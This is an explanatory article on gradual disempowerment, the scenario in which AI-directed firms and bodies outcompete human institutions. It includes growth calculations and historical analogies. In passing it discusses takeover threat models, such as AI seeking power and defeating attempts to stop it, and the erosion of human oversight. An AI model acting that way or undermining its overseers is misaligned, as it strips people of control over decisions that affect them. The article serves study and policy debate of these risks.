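# Competition between AI-directed organisations and human institutions as a route to a gradual transfer of power

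## How AI-directed organisations could displace human institutions

An AI-directed organisation is a firm (an "AI-run firm"), fund or public body in which AI systems make the main decisions, whoever owns it or formally heads it. Researchers have described a scenario in which such organisations become more efficient than human-run companies, investment funds and government departments, and take over their work over years or decades. Nobody would have to seize power, because customers would choose the faster supplier and investors the better return. As AI replaced human participation, people would slowly end up with much less influence over the economy, culture and the state than they have now. This outcome is called gradual disempowerment.

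People with savings may keep a stake in whatever the economy becomes by buying shares in AI-run firms, but their investment may also help those firms outgrow human-run rivals. Once those rivals are gone, the shares may give their owners little power.

### Institutions and degrees of AI direction

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, defines institutions as systems of established and prevalent social rules that structure how people interact, a definition that covers money and language as well as organisations. *Prospects for institutional research* counts states, banks, firms and universities as institutions of a special sort, because they have rules about who belongs and who is in charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, sociologists typically use the word for complex social forms that reproduce themselves, such as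 governments, hospitals and business corporations. A bank, for example, outlives its founders because it keeps filling their posts, and it could start filling them with software while keeping its name, contracts and legal identity. An incumbent human institution is an existing firm, government, court, bank or other body in which people still make the main decisions.

AI direction comes in degrees. A freight company could pass through all of them:

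| Degree of AI direction | In the freight company | What people still hold |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, routinely followed | Software recommends prices and routes, and managers nearly always accept | The decision, at least formally |
| AI decides, people can veto | Software signs contracts, and the board can cancel them | A power to stop things |
| AI decides, people only own | Shareholders collect dividends and have no practical say | A claim to income |
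| No person owns or decides | Other companies of the same kind hold the shares | Nothing inside the company |

The bottom entry in the table is one form of what lawyers call an algorithmic entity, a company or other legal entity that software controls with no human in charge.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a close parallel for single AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. It sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and general direction but may be unable to take over. As the agent's autonomy increases further, the user becomes an approver and finally an observer. Besides users, an organisation has owners, creditors and regulators, so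 a scale for organisations needs to treat ownership separately.

Feng and colleagues mainly claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult the user before every action. This is plainly right for one developer with one product. It is much less clear that a firm can keep requiring consultation after its competitors have stopped, and much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about whether it can.

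A firm can also move down the table without anyone changing its rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research that began with the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, discuss automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people annotated data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. These are modest effects in narrow tasks, and neither study involved company boards. But the value of a veto depends on the judgement of whoever holds it, and both studies give some reason to expect that judgement to weaken with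 disuse.

### Wealth, power and the rights of an owner

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses a looser notion of power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of aim. Money counts as power in Bales's sense, but in Weber's sense it is a means of securing outcomes that only sometimes works. A rich person can buy what others are willing to sell, but getting a law repealed or a chief executive dismissed also depends on votes, offices and courts.

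A company share normally combines cash-flow rights, the claim to part of the company's income, with control rights, the power to decide what the company does. The two are easy to separate. Some companies sell shares without votes, and a small saver in an index fund has a claim on the profits of hundreds of companies but almost no influence on any of them. Such savers do reasonably well because directors, large investors and judges exercise control on their behalf, or at least under legal duties to them. In a firm that people own but AI controls, savers rely instead on alignment, the degree to which an AI system or an organisation follows the wishes of the people it should serve.

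Control might also pass to AI systems by agreement. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that AI systems run and people own, and considers the case in which the AI has aims its owner does not share. If the company were performing well, the owner might rationally offer the AI a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the company's assets for those aims. Some of the growth of human-owned wealth would then come under the control of AI systems, even though nobody had been cheated. The fraction of growth that does so is the leakage rate, *a*, which was the central issue in the 2024 debate about ownership.

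Bales distinguishes three things that could happen to people. Domination means that someone else exercises illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation takes away their capacity to build a good life, including finding food and shelter or forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's collective loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He devised these categories for a seizure of power by AI, but they also suit a gradual transfer. Dividends protect those who receive them fairly well against incapacitation but may do very little against disenfranchisement. Recipients could therefore suffer relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but stay well off, without suffering absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the means to meet basic needs. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) goes further and gives reasons to doubt that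 owners can keep long-term control at all when the economic system changes, partly because the change can alter what counts as capital, as industry once did to land.

### Three routes to displacement

**New entrants take the business.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical supply chain in which a steel company's purchasing algorithm requests quotes. Automated suppliers answer in seconds, while suppliers with human sales teams need hours or days to check stock and consult a manager, so the algorithm learns to buy from the automated ones. Some executives see the danger and try to bring back human approval, but a chief executive who does so finds that her company takes hours to close deals while competitors take minutes.

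In this fictional story, speed matters more than it does in most real purchasing. A steel buyer also cares about price, quality and whether the supplier will still be in business next year. A bigger problem with the story is that the slow suppliers could buy the same software as the fast ones, and would then keep their customers.

**Incumbents hand over decisions to keep up.** Buying AI software keeps a company in business, but the company may stop being a human institution as a result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how each gain in efficiency deepens a firm's dependence on AI. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, the firm needs more AI just to follow what is going on. Managers then give way to AI decision-makers through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

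*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which firms automate even though their managers foresee the harm to their own business. Several identical firms each choose what fraction of their workers to replace with AI. Workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce the spending on which every firm depends. But a firm that automates keeps all of its savings, while the lost sales are spread across all the firms. In the limiting case where every task is equally easy to automate, the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Every firm replaces its whole workforce, although they would all have made higher profits if they had all held back. A voluntary agreement does not help, because each firm gains by breaking it. Retraining workers and giving them shares in the firm reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

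The model concerns jobs, and a firm can dismiss most of its staff while its directors still make every decision. But the same logic applies to delegating decisions to AI, perhaps with more force. Firms in the model eventually lose profits, which gives them some reason to hold back. A general loss of human influence over the economy would not appear in any firm's accounts, so firms would lack even that reason.

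**Public bodies lose the ability to check either process.** Governments could in principle stop both, since they already license banks, break up monopolies and ban some profitable activities. In the supply-chain story, several governments pass laws requiring human oversight of major business decisions, but only after they notice that automated companies control most manufacturing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains why such oversight might fail. AI systems may make important decisions in ways too opaque, complex or fast for people to supervise, or people may have little incentive to try. The obvious remedy is for regulators to use AI to supervise AI, but they would then start down the same scale as the firms.

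*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that each transfer of a decision to a more reliable automated system could be reasonable, even as the transfers together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions, revise objectives and change how they use AI. The paper adds that this dependence need not lead to disempowerment, which would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

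Whether people keep power therefore depends largely on the state. If AI-run firms dominated business but elected governments could still tax, regulate and dissolve them, people would have lost many jobs and control of many companies but kept the power that matters most. *How to Count AIs* relies on this point to answer the objection that the corporations it proposes would hasten disempowerment. It argues that people will still have the vote, their representatives and the power to regulate AI, so the safeguards have to be political. This is a good answer as long as voters still control an administration that can find out what the firms are doing and make them stop.

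### How this differs from a takeover or a seizure of power

Bales uses the term "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He distinguishes this from a world that AI has made too complex for people to understand or shape. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems work to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, where society comes to rely on AI for its decisions.

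An AI takeover and gradual displacement call for different evidence. The argument that AI could take over depends on AI systems pursuing goals, seeking power as a means to them and being able to defeat attempts to stop them. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI. Gradual displacement could happen even if AI systems never deceived anyone and each faithfully served its own firm, because competition among the firms could still remove people from one decision after another. Tests showing that an AI system is honest and willing to accept shutdown are therefore reassuring about a takeover but provide little evidence about displacement.

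A small group of people could also use AI to take power. Stead and Hobbs call this extreme AI-driven power concentration when it severely disempowers a majority and becomes too entrenched for anyone to contest or reverse. The winner in such a case is a head of state or a company's leadership, whose wishes the AI systems carry out, whereas gradual displacement may have no human winner.

In practice the three could overlap. Stead and Hobbs point out that people have always had some influence over rulers and owners, who needed workers, soldiers and officials. Automation weakens that influence, whoever benefits. If a few families owned most AI-run firms and could still direct them, displacement would have concentrated power. In Bales's summary, one reason to take a takeover seriously is that people will already have given AI systems a great deal of power.

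### How long displacement could take

Selection is the process by which organisations that grow faster or survive longer come to make up more of the whole. A short calculation shows how fast it works by itself. Suppose that AI-run firms hold 1% of all business capital and human-run firms the other 99%. Let the first stock, *A*, grow at a constant rate *gA* and the second, *H*, at a constant rate *gH*, with all returns reinvested. The ratio of the two is then

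A(t) / H(t) = (1/99) × e^((gA − gH)t)

AI-run firms that start with 1% of all capital will hold half of it after ln 99 ÷ (gA − gH) years, or about 4.6 divided by the difference between the growth rates. Here gA is the growth rate of AI-run firms' capital and gH is that of human-run firms' capital, and the time depends only on the difference between them.

| Growth margin of AI-run firms | Years to 10% of capital | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
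|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 240 | 460 | 679 |
| 5 points | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 10 points | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 20 points | 12 | 23 | 34 |

Even with a 5-point margin, which is large for an ordinary business, AI-run firms would take most of a century to hold as much capital as human-run firms. After 25 years they would hold only 3.4% of capital. With a 20-point margin, they would catch up within a working lifetime.

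The constant margin is a strong assumption. A forum post, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, defends a similar one. It argues that human-run companies become less efficient as they grow, while a company of AI agents stays efficient at any size, so the fastest-growing one absorbs the rest. But AI-run firms would presumably enter the easiest markets first and then have to compete with each other, which should reduce their returns. Trials of AI-run businesses in 2025 and 2026 offer the first direct evidence on whether they have a margin at all.

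The calculation also leaves out investors, who could move capital into AI-run firms directly. If they moved just 2% of human-run capital each year, AI-run firms with a 5-point growth advantage would draw level after 21 years instead of 92. The same arithmetic applies when an incumbent hands its decisions to AI, since its capital becomes AI-run without being sold. If 2% of human-run capital converted this way each year, AI-run firms would hold half of all capital in about 34 years, even if they grew no faster than other firms. The conversion of incumbents could therefore matter far more than the faster growth of start-ups.

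Laws could work in the other direction. A tax on AI-run firms, or a rule that a person must approve their larger contracts, would lower *gA*. With no conversion, their share would stay the same at a margin of zero and shrink at a negative margin. A law could also forbid conversion in some areas, such as banking or the courts. The date of such a law would matter as much as its content. At a margin of 5 points, a legislature that waited until AI-run firms held a tenth of all capital would have 48 years to prepare if there were no conversion, and about four if 2% of human-run capital converted every year.

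## Earlier cases of one kind of institution displacing another

The growth calculation treats displacement as a race between two stocks of capital. In past cases, people also copied the new institution, left to join it, or used the law to hold it back. Displacement took anywhere from decades to several centuries. Investors in the new institution often kept an income from it but seldom kept control.

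### Territorial states, the Hanseatic League and the city-states

Around 1300, three fairly new kinds of political organisation were competing for the profits of long-distance trade in Europe. The kings of England and France were building territorial states, each with one supreme authority inside fixed borders. In northern Italy, cities such as Venice and Florence ruled the towns around them. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of 160 to 200 trading towns, controlled most of northern Europe's trade.

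It was not obvious that kings would prevail over city-states. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland possessions had about 60% more revenue than France. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt starts his explanation of why sovereign states won with the cost of doing business, and rejects the common claim that they won because they were larger and better at war. He also sets out his explanation in *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994).

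Medieval merchants faced different coins, weights and legal customs in almost every lordship. Northern France alone had about 300 codes of customary law. The French kings declared royal coin the only currency of the realm, and the number of mints fell from roughly 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century. The kings also banned trial by combat and let people appeal from local courts to higher ones. They had selfish reasons for these reforms, since trade brought in taxes and the towns gave them political and financial support in return.

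Nobody in the Hanseatic League could give such orders. A town that manipulated its own weights kept the gain, while every member shared the damage to the League's reputation. Diplomacy suffered in the same way, because the League negotiated treaties collectively, but each town decided whether to ratify them. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns to tell which ships were entitled to the League's privileges. The League refused, fearing that England would make separate deals with its members.

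According to Spruyt, German princes then copied the administration and law of territorial states, and towns left the League for a prince's protection or declared themselves small states. Finally, at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the League, though they admitted three of its members, Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck, as individual cities. Other rulers accepted the Italian city-states because they had borders and a government that could sign agreements for everyone. The city-states declined slowly and survived until Napoleon absorbed them.

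The merchants who backed the kings most resemble investors in a newcomer in this case. They gained safer and cheaper trade, but royal law gradually replaced the merchant law they had administered themselves.

Spruyt compares only a few cases, and he accepts that other things were changing too, including trade routes and the migration of the herring on which the League depended. The displacement was also less complete than his account might suggest. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), which uses data on all European states between 1100 and 1790, finds that small political units continued to thrive well into the supposed age of the large state. Yet the average state with at least one city lasted less than a century, according to *The entrepreneurial state* in Works in Progress, so a type of organisation can last much longer than the individual organisations that belong to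 it.

*Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee, 2018) offers another explanation of why rulers recognised each other. It models the system of states as a cartel, in which rulers keep tax revenue high by limiting competition to govern. If it is right, recognition protected the rulers who had it, whether or not they governed well. Incumbent human institutions now have a similar power over AI-directed organisations, because courts and banks decide who can own property, sign a contract or open an account.

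### The British landed aristocracy

At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of Britain's great fortunes and dominated Parliament. According to David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), they made up nearly nine in ten British millionaires between 1809 and 1879, but only a third between 1880 and 1914.

The share of Britain's very rich whose fortunes came from land kept falling. In *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich*, Scott (2021) used tax records to identify living people with incomes above £50,000 in 1928–29, roughly what £1 million of capital would yield. Of those he could classify, 9.4% had fortunes based on land. An earlier study of wills found a landed share of 15.9% for 1920 to 1939, but wills probably overstate it, because an estate passes from father to son once a generation, while a self-made millionaire tends to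 hold a fortune for longer before dying. The richest landowners, the Dukes of Bedford and Westminster, had the seventh and eighth largest incomes in the country. The shipping magnate Sir John Ellerman, whose father had left £600, received more than four times as much as either of them.

Landowners lost political office over much the same period. In *The British Political Elite* (1963), W. L. Guttsman counted 27 aristocrats among the 49 people who sat in cabinet between 1868 and 1886, 49 among 101 between 1886 and 1916, and 25 among 108 between 1916 and 1935. In 1911 the House of Lords, where hereditary peers sat, lost its power to veto most legislation.

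Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, find this puzzling, since a rich and educated elite should have been well placed to profit from technologies that needed investment. In their theory, middle-class families worked in occupations that rewarded effort, skill and experience, so they taught their children patience and a work ethic, which industry later rewarded. Families that lived on rents taught their children to enjoy leisure.

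Many landowners invested in the new economy. In the 1820s the Marquess of Stafford was drawing a large income from the Bridgewater Canal when promoters proposed a competing railway between Liverpool and Manchester. He bought 1,000 shares in the railway, about a fifth of the total, and obtained the right to name three of its directors. His family remained among the richest in Britain. The seventh Duke of Devonshire invested heavily in steel, shipbuilding and docks at Barrow-in-Furness. He did well in the boom of the early 1870s, but had to keep supporting the companies when trade collapsed. Owners of coal-bearing land took less risk by collecting royalties from the mining companies, until an act of 1938 nationalised the coal and paid them about £66 million in compensation.

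Stafford's three directors were unusual. *Active Controllers or Wealthy Rentiers?* (2015) finds from ownership records that many large shareholders in Victorian public companies had limited voting rights and neither sat on the board nor had a relative on it, so they were entitled to a share of the profits without having much control. By contrast, Scott found that at least three-quarters of the named millionaires in his 1928–29 sample took an active part in running a business.

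Passive owners stayed rich for longer than the usual account of aristocratic decline suggests. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton collected probate values, the official record of wealth at death, for 3,074 hereditary peers. Peers' fortunes did not shrink during the late nineteenth-century agricultural depression, even though farmland lost well over half its value. Their fortunes began to fall only after the First World War, roughly in line with those of other rich people. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had moved money out of land well before the depression.

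That inference is plausible but less certain than it looks. The figures exclude settled land, the family estates that an heir could not freely sell, and so leave out much of the property that the depression would have hit hardest. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) finds that governments gave new peerages to businessmen who were much richer than the old landed families, which raised the average and masked a decline between the wars.

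War, economic shocks and taxation caused much of the aristocracy's later decline. Scott and Walker, in *The Comfortable, the Rich, and the Super-Rich*, attribute most of the fall in British income inequality between 1911 and 1949 to a collapse in the capital incomes of the very rich. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 20% to 40% after the First World War and reached 80% after the Second. Bond and Morton found a sharp drop in the recorded wealth of peers who succeeded to their titles from 1920 onwards, although they think that some of the money went into trusts and gifts rather than to the Treasury. Even so, the journalist Allister Heath reports a count in which 15 of Britain's 100 richest men in 1990 came from the gentry or aristocracy.

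British landowners lost their veto over legislation in 1911, and Parliament imposed the heaviest taxes on their fortunes afterwards. That order of events is more worrying than how much wealth they had left at the end. Once owners lose control of the state, other people set the terms on which they keep their wealth, which is one reason why writers such as Beren use the aristocracy as an analogy for human owners in an AI economy. But some aristocratic families stayed very comfortable for several generations after losing political dominance.

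### The East India Company

The East India Company was a business that began to act as a government, and the British state later regained control of it. Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It could then use Indian taxes to pay soldiers and buy goods for export.

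Local money had helped the East India Company gain power in Bengal. The Jagat Seths, the region's leading bankers, financed the company and supported the plot against the ruler in 1757, presumably expecting to do business with his successor. A later ruler had the heads of the family killed in 1763, as he fought to free himself from the company. By 1772 the company had tax revenue of its own and no longer needed the family. It moved the Bengal treasury to its base at Calcutta that year, and the family lost what remained of its position as the government's banker.

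In the same year, the company ran short of cash and asked for a loan, which gave Parliament an opportunity to intervene. Parliament then took control in steps over the next 85 years.

| Year | What Parliament did | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent £1.4 million, limited dividends until repayment and created a governor-general with a council | Its trade and most of its control over government in India |
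| 1784 | Put civil, military and tax policy under a government Board of Control | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Ended the monopoly of trade with India | The monopoly of the China and tea trades |
| 1833 | Ended the company's commercial business | Administration of India on the government's behalf |
| 1853 | Opened the Indian civil service to competitive examination | Administration, with some directors now chosen by the Crown |
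| 1858 | Transferred its territory and powers to the Crown after the rebellion of 1857 | A small office to pay dividends |

The shareholders did very well out of this. The 1833 act promised them 10.5% a year on the face value of their stock, paid from India's revenues, and in 1874 the government bought them out at twice face value. They gave up all their important control rights but kept their cash-flow rights almost intact, at the expense of Indian taxpayers.

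Parliament had a good deal of leverage because the company needed it to renew the charter and provide loans, and the directors lived in London, within reach of British courts. Even so, reform was slow, partly because many members of Parliament owned East India stock or had friends in the company's service. The company conquered most of the subcontinent while Parliament was increasing its control over it. The people the company governed did not recover any power in 1858, because one foreign authority replaced another. The case is therefore encouraging only as evidence that a determined state can subdue a corporation that still depends on it.

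### Survival without foresight

Kings, princes and legislators made deliberate choices in all three cases. The economist Armen Alchian described a process that can work without such choices. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) he argued that firms cannot maximise profit in any strict sense when the future is uncertain, because each possible action has a range of outcomes. But firms that happen to make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and the rest eventually disappear.

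Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the remaining travellers will be, even though none of them planned the journey well. The economist can also predict what would happen if someone moved the petrol stations. Among firms, imitation speeds up this kind of selection. Firms copy whatever they think made others successful, and an imperfect copy sometimes works better than the original.

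On this argument, a firm only has to beat the rivals it actually faces, so the winners may be far from the best possible. Selection also depends only on profit, so a firm that had good reasons to keep people in charge instead of AI would gain no advantage from doing so unless customers paid for it.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained why established organisations may fail to adapt in time. *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) lists the obstacles: money sunk in equipment and staff, managers with incomplete information, departments that defend their budgets, and customs that nobody wants to reconsider. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) adds that inertia is partly a by-product of success. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. Reliability requires stable routines,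 which make change hard.

Hannan and Freeman think that changes to an organisation's core are much more dangerous than other changes. The core consists of its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. Changing the core exposes an old organisation to the same high risk of failure as a new one, even if the change would eventually have helped. Giving an AI system the power to make a bank's main decisions would change at least the bank's forms of authority and its main technology. On this theory, many incumbents would put off the change for too long or fail while making it, and new AI-run firms would take their customers.

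The evidence from productivity is more mixed. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan, followed individual American factories from 1977 to 1987 and divided the growth of manufacturing productivity into four parts. It measured productivity as output relative to all inputs, including labour, machinery and materials.

| Source of growth | Share of the total |
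|---|---|
| Surviving factories improved, holding their market shares fixed | 48% |
| Market share moved towards factories that were already more productive | −8% |
| Factories that improved also gained market share | 34% |
| New factories replaced less productive ones that closed | 26% |

Entry and exit therefore accounted for about a quarter of the growth over a decade. When the researchers measured output per hour of labour instead, the share from improvement at surviving factories rose to 77%, but the share from entry and exit barely changed.

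In American retailing, by contrast, a 2006 study by the same three economists found that new stores replacing less productive ones accounted for nearly all the growth in labour productivity in the 1990s. Many of the new stores belonged to national chains, and many of those that closed were independent shops with a single site. An established firm can thus displace its rivals by opening new branches, without first reforming its old ones.

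In *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow studied American private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They concluded that most growth came from existing firms, and that more came from firms improving their own products than from firms taking over competitors' markets. They inferred this from patterns of job creation and loss, because the data do not record innovations directly.

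These findings suggest that incumbents are usually converted rather than replaced by start-ups. They do not refute Hannan and Freeman, since a firm can improve its products for decades without changing who makes its decisions.

### Where selection is weak

Many inefficient firms survive competition, even in open markets. Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that, in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Customers may not know about the better supplier, it may be too far away, or switching may be too much trouble.

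Governments and banks can weaken selection much further. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) estimates that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30% to 50% in China and 40% to 60% in India if capital and labour were distributed among factories as efficiently as in the United States. In Japan, after share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, large banks kept lending to borrowers who could not repay, partly to avoid admitting losses. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) found that healthy firms invested less and created fewer jobs in industries with many such borrowers. A government could use similar means to preserve human-run firms, probably with a similar loss of growth.

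A new kind of institution can also gain ground when competition is weak. Britain had no effective anti-trust law between the wars, and Scott found that its business millionaires clustered in industries where cartels, mergers or licences kept competitors out. Eight sectors, including tobacco, brewing and shipping, supplied 42% of the millionaires but only about 16% of the country's profits. Some cartels set prices high enough to keep their weakest members in business. AI-run firms could likewise come to dominate an industry through privileged access to computing power or data, even if their human-run rivals were no less efficient.

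## First accounts of an economy that runs without people, 1998 to 2019

The Hanseatic League, the British landed families and the East India Company lost power to institutions that still needed people as workers, soldiers and customers. From 1998, a few economists, philosophers and bloggers tried to work out what would happen if power passed to institutions that did not need people at all.

### Hanson's model of wages and growth

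In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson announced a growth model, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on an internet mailing list. The fuller version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes two ways a machine can affect a worker's wage. It can complement her by doing a different job well, which makes her own job more valuable, as good accounting software does for a sales manager. It can also substitute for her by doing her job.

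The simplest form of the model has one equation for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. Labour includes both human workers and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines cost more than they could earn, nobody buys them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they pay for themselves, investors keep buying until the wage settles at

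wage = P × (r + d)

where P is the price of a machine, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which P is falling. The owner of a machine has to earn interest on the purchase and also make up for its loss of value. If r and d are constant, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

Hanson used assumptions that he considered conservative: the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. With these numbers, world output grows by 4.3% a year before machines can replace workers and by 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. Labour has a weight of 0.25 in his example and ordinary computers only 0.02, so output responds far more strongly to cheaper computers once they count as labour. The first row of the table shows Hanson's own case, and the other rows show the results of his formula with slower falls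 in computer prices.

| Computer prices halve every | Yearly growth before machines replace workers | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% |

Both of the model's dramatic results therefore depend on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, growth would rise only moderately and wages would stay level.

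In the model, people who keep a constant fraction of all capital see their income grow with the economy, even as wages fall below what a person needs to live. *What the Future Holds* reports a conversation in which Hanson accepted much the same picture, with people living well above subsistence among far more numerous machines that earn only their upkeep. But the constant fraction is only a supposition, equivalent to a leakage rate of zero, and nothing in the model explains why people would keep it.

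Wages could also recover if customers insisted on human service. In one variation, Hanson lets people keep a set of jobs with a weight of 0.05, a fifth of labour's original weight. Output then doubles every 27 months, and wages rise along with it. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group, the economist Tyler Cowen expects something like this. Cowen thinks machines will always complement people, and gives the example of a doctor who works largely as a friend, persuader and motivational coach. Rich patients would keep paying for this. Hanson's variation suggests that Cowen could be right about wages even if machines took most jobs, as long as demand for human company grew as fast as the rest of the economy.

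In another version of the model, machines take over jobs one by one, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. On plausible-looking numbers, machines could go from doing a quarter of all types of job to three-quarters in four years, but only if output per person grew by an average of 22% a year over that period.

To show that such growth rates were not absurd, Hanson cited his earlier projection from economic history. Its median estimate was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which did not happen. This failure discredits the projection more than the model, which gives no date and predicts rapid growth only when machines can do most jobs.

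### Bostrom on competition and capital

Nothing in Hanson's model takes capital away from its human owners. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a form of competition that might. Bostrom imagined a population that included uploads, computer simulations of particular human brains. Some agents spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as music, humour and love, while others put everything into growing and multiplying. If nobody interferes, the second kind eventually owns almost everything, and the things that made life worthwhile disappear even as the economy becomes richer and more complex.

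Agents who spend part of their returns on enjoyment gradually lose their share of wealth to those who reinvest everything, and they lose it faster when returns are higher. Suppose that everyone earns 5% a year, and that most agents spend a tenth of this on enjoyment while agents who together hold 1% of all wealth reinvest everything. The reinvesting agents' wealth grows half a percentage point a year faster, so they would need about 920 years to own half of all wealth. If returns rose to 45%, as growth does in Hanson's model, the gap would be 4.5 points and they would need only about a century.

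Bostrom also considered agents who outsource parts of their thinking. An uploaded mind might hire a specialised program to do its arithmetic, then another to write its letters, and finally one to make its decisions. Those who insisted on thinking for themselves might enjoy it, but they would lose ground to agents who outsourced to better programs. In the worst case, the surviving economy would contain no conscious beings at all. Bostrom concluded that the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy to change what competition rewards, because any group that held back alone would grow more slowly than the rest.

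Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied similar reasoning to a "multipolar" scenario, in which many AI powers exist and none takes over. He assumed cheap digital minds, light regulation and secure property rights. Human workers would then be in the position of horses after the tractor arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. The number later recovered to almost 10 million, mainly because people had become rich enough to ride for pleasure.

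People, unlike horses, can own capital. Bostrom put capital's share of world income at about 30% and expected it to approach 100% once machines did the work. Anyone with a funded pension could then become extremely rich. Someone with no savings would need charity or a government willing to tax the owners of capital. Even in Denmark and Sweden, about 30% of people reported debts larger than their assets.

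The rise in capital's share of income would also make it easier for owners to keep their share of the economy. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a person who holds 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of its output, because most output goes to workers as wages. If nearly all income went to capital, the same person would receive about 1%, and could reinvest it to keep that share indefinitely. A later essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, adds that families without capital at the time of the change could stay poor for ever.

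But Bostrom doubted that human investors could earn as much as machine investors. A rich and clever investor can usually get a better return than one who is only rich, and machines would be cleverer than people. People could hire an AI to manage their savings, but they would get the full machine return only if it served them perfectly and charged them nothing. Otherwise, machines would come to own almost the entire economy.

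This would not necessarily make people poor. If human-owned wealth grew at 5% a year and machine-owned wealth at 10%, people would be about 99 times as rich by the time machines had gone from owning 1% of the total to owning half. People would have lost relative power but be much better off in absolute terms, as long as their property was safe. Bostrom's optimistic case assumes that it would be, but he thought it might not be, because machines that were better at business might also be better at taking wealth from people, legally or otherwise. British landowners discovered in the twentieth century how much the security of property depends on who controls the legislature.

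Bostrom's picture is out of date in its reliance on copying human brains, since developers built the AI systems of the 2020s by training them on large amounts of data. But his comparison of human and machine returns applies equally well to these systems.

### Alexander's battery company

Bostrom concentrated on individual minds and their savings. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he described as inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, the blogger Scott Alexander instead followed a single firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants technology to improve the human race, its workers have families to support, its chief executive is saving for a yacht, and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car and drives her child to football practice.

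The company then replaces its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better battery designs, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each decision raises profits. Next, a venture capital fund controlled by an algorithm buys the company, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Nobody in particular now benefits from the batteries. If the same thing happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated firms that built mines, railways and more robots, and measured economic growth would be excellent.

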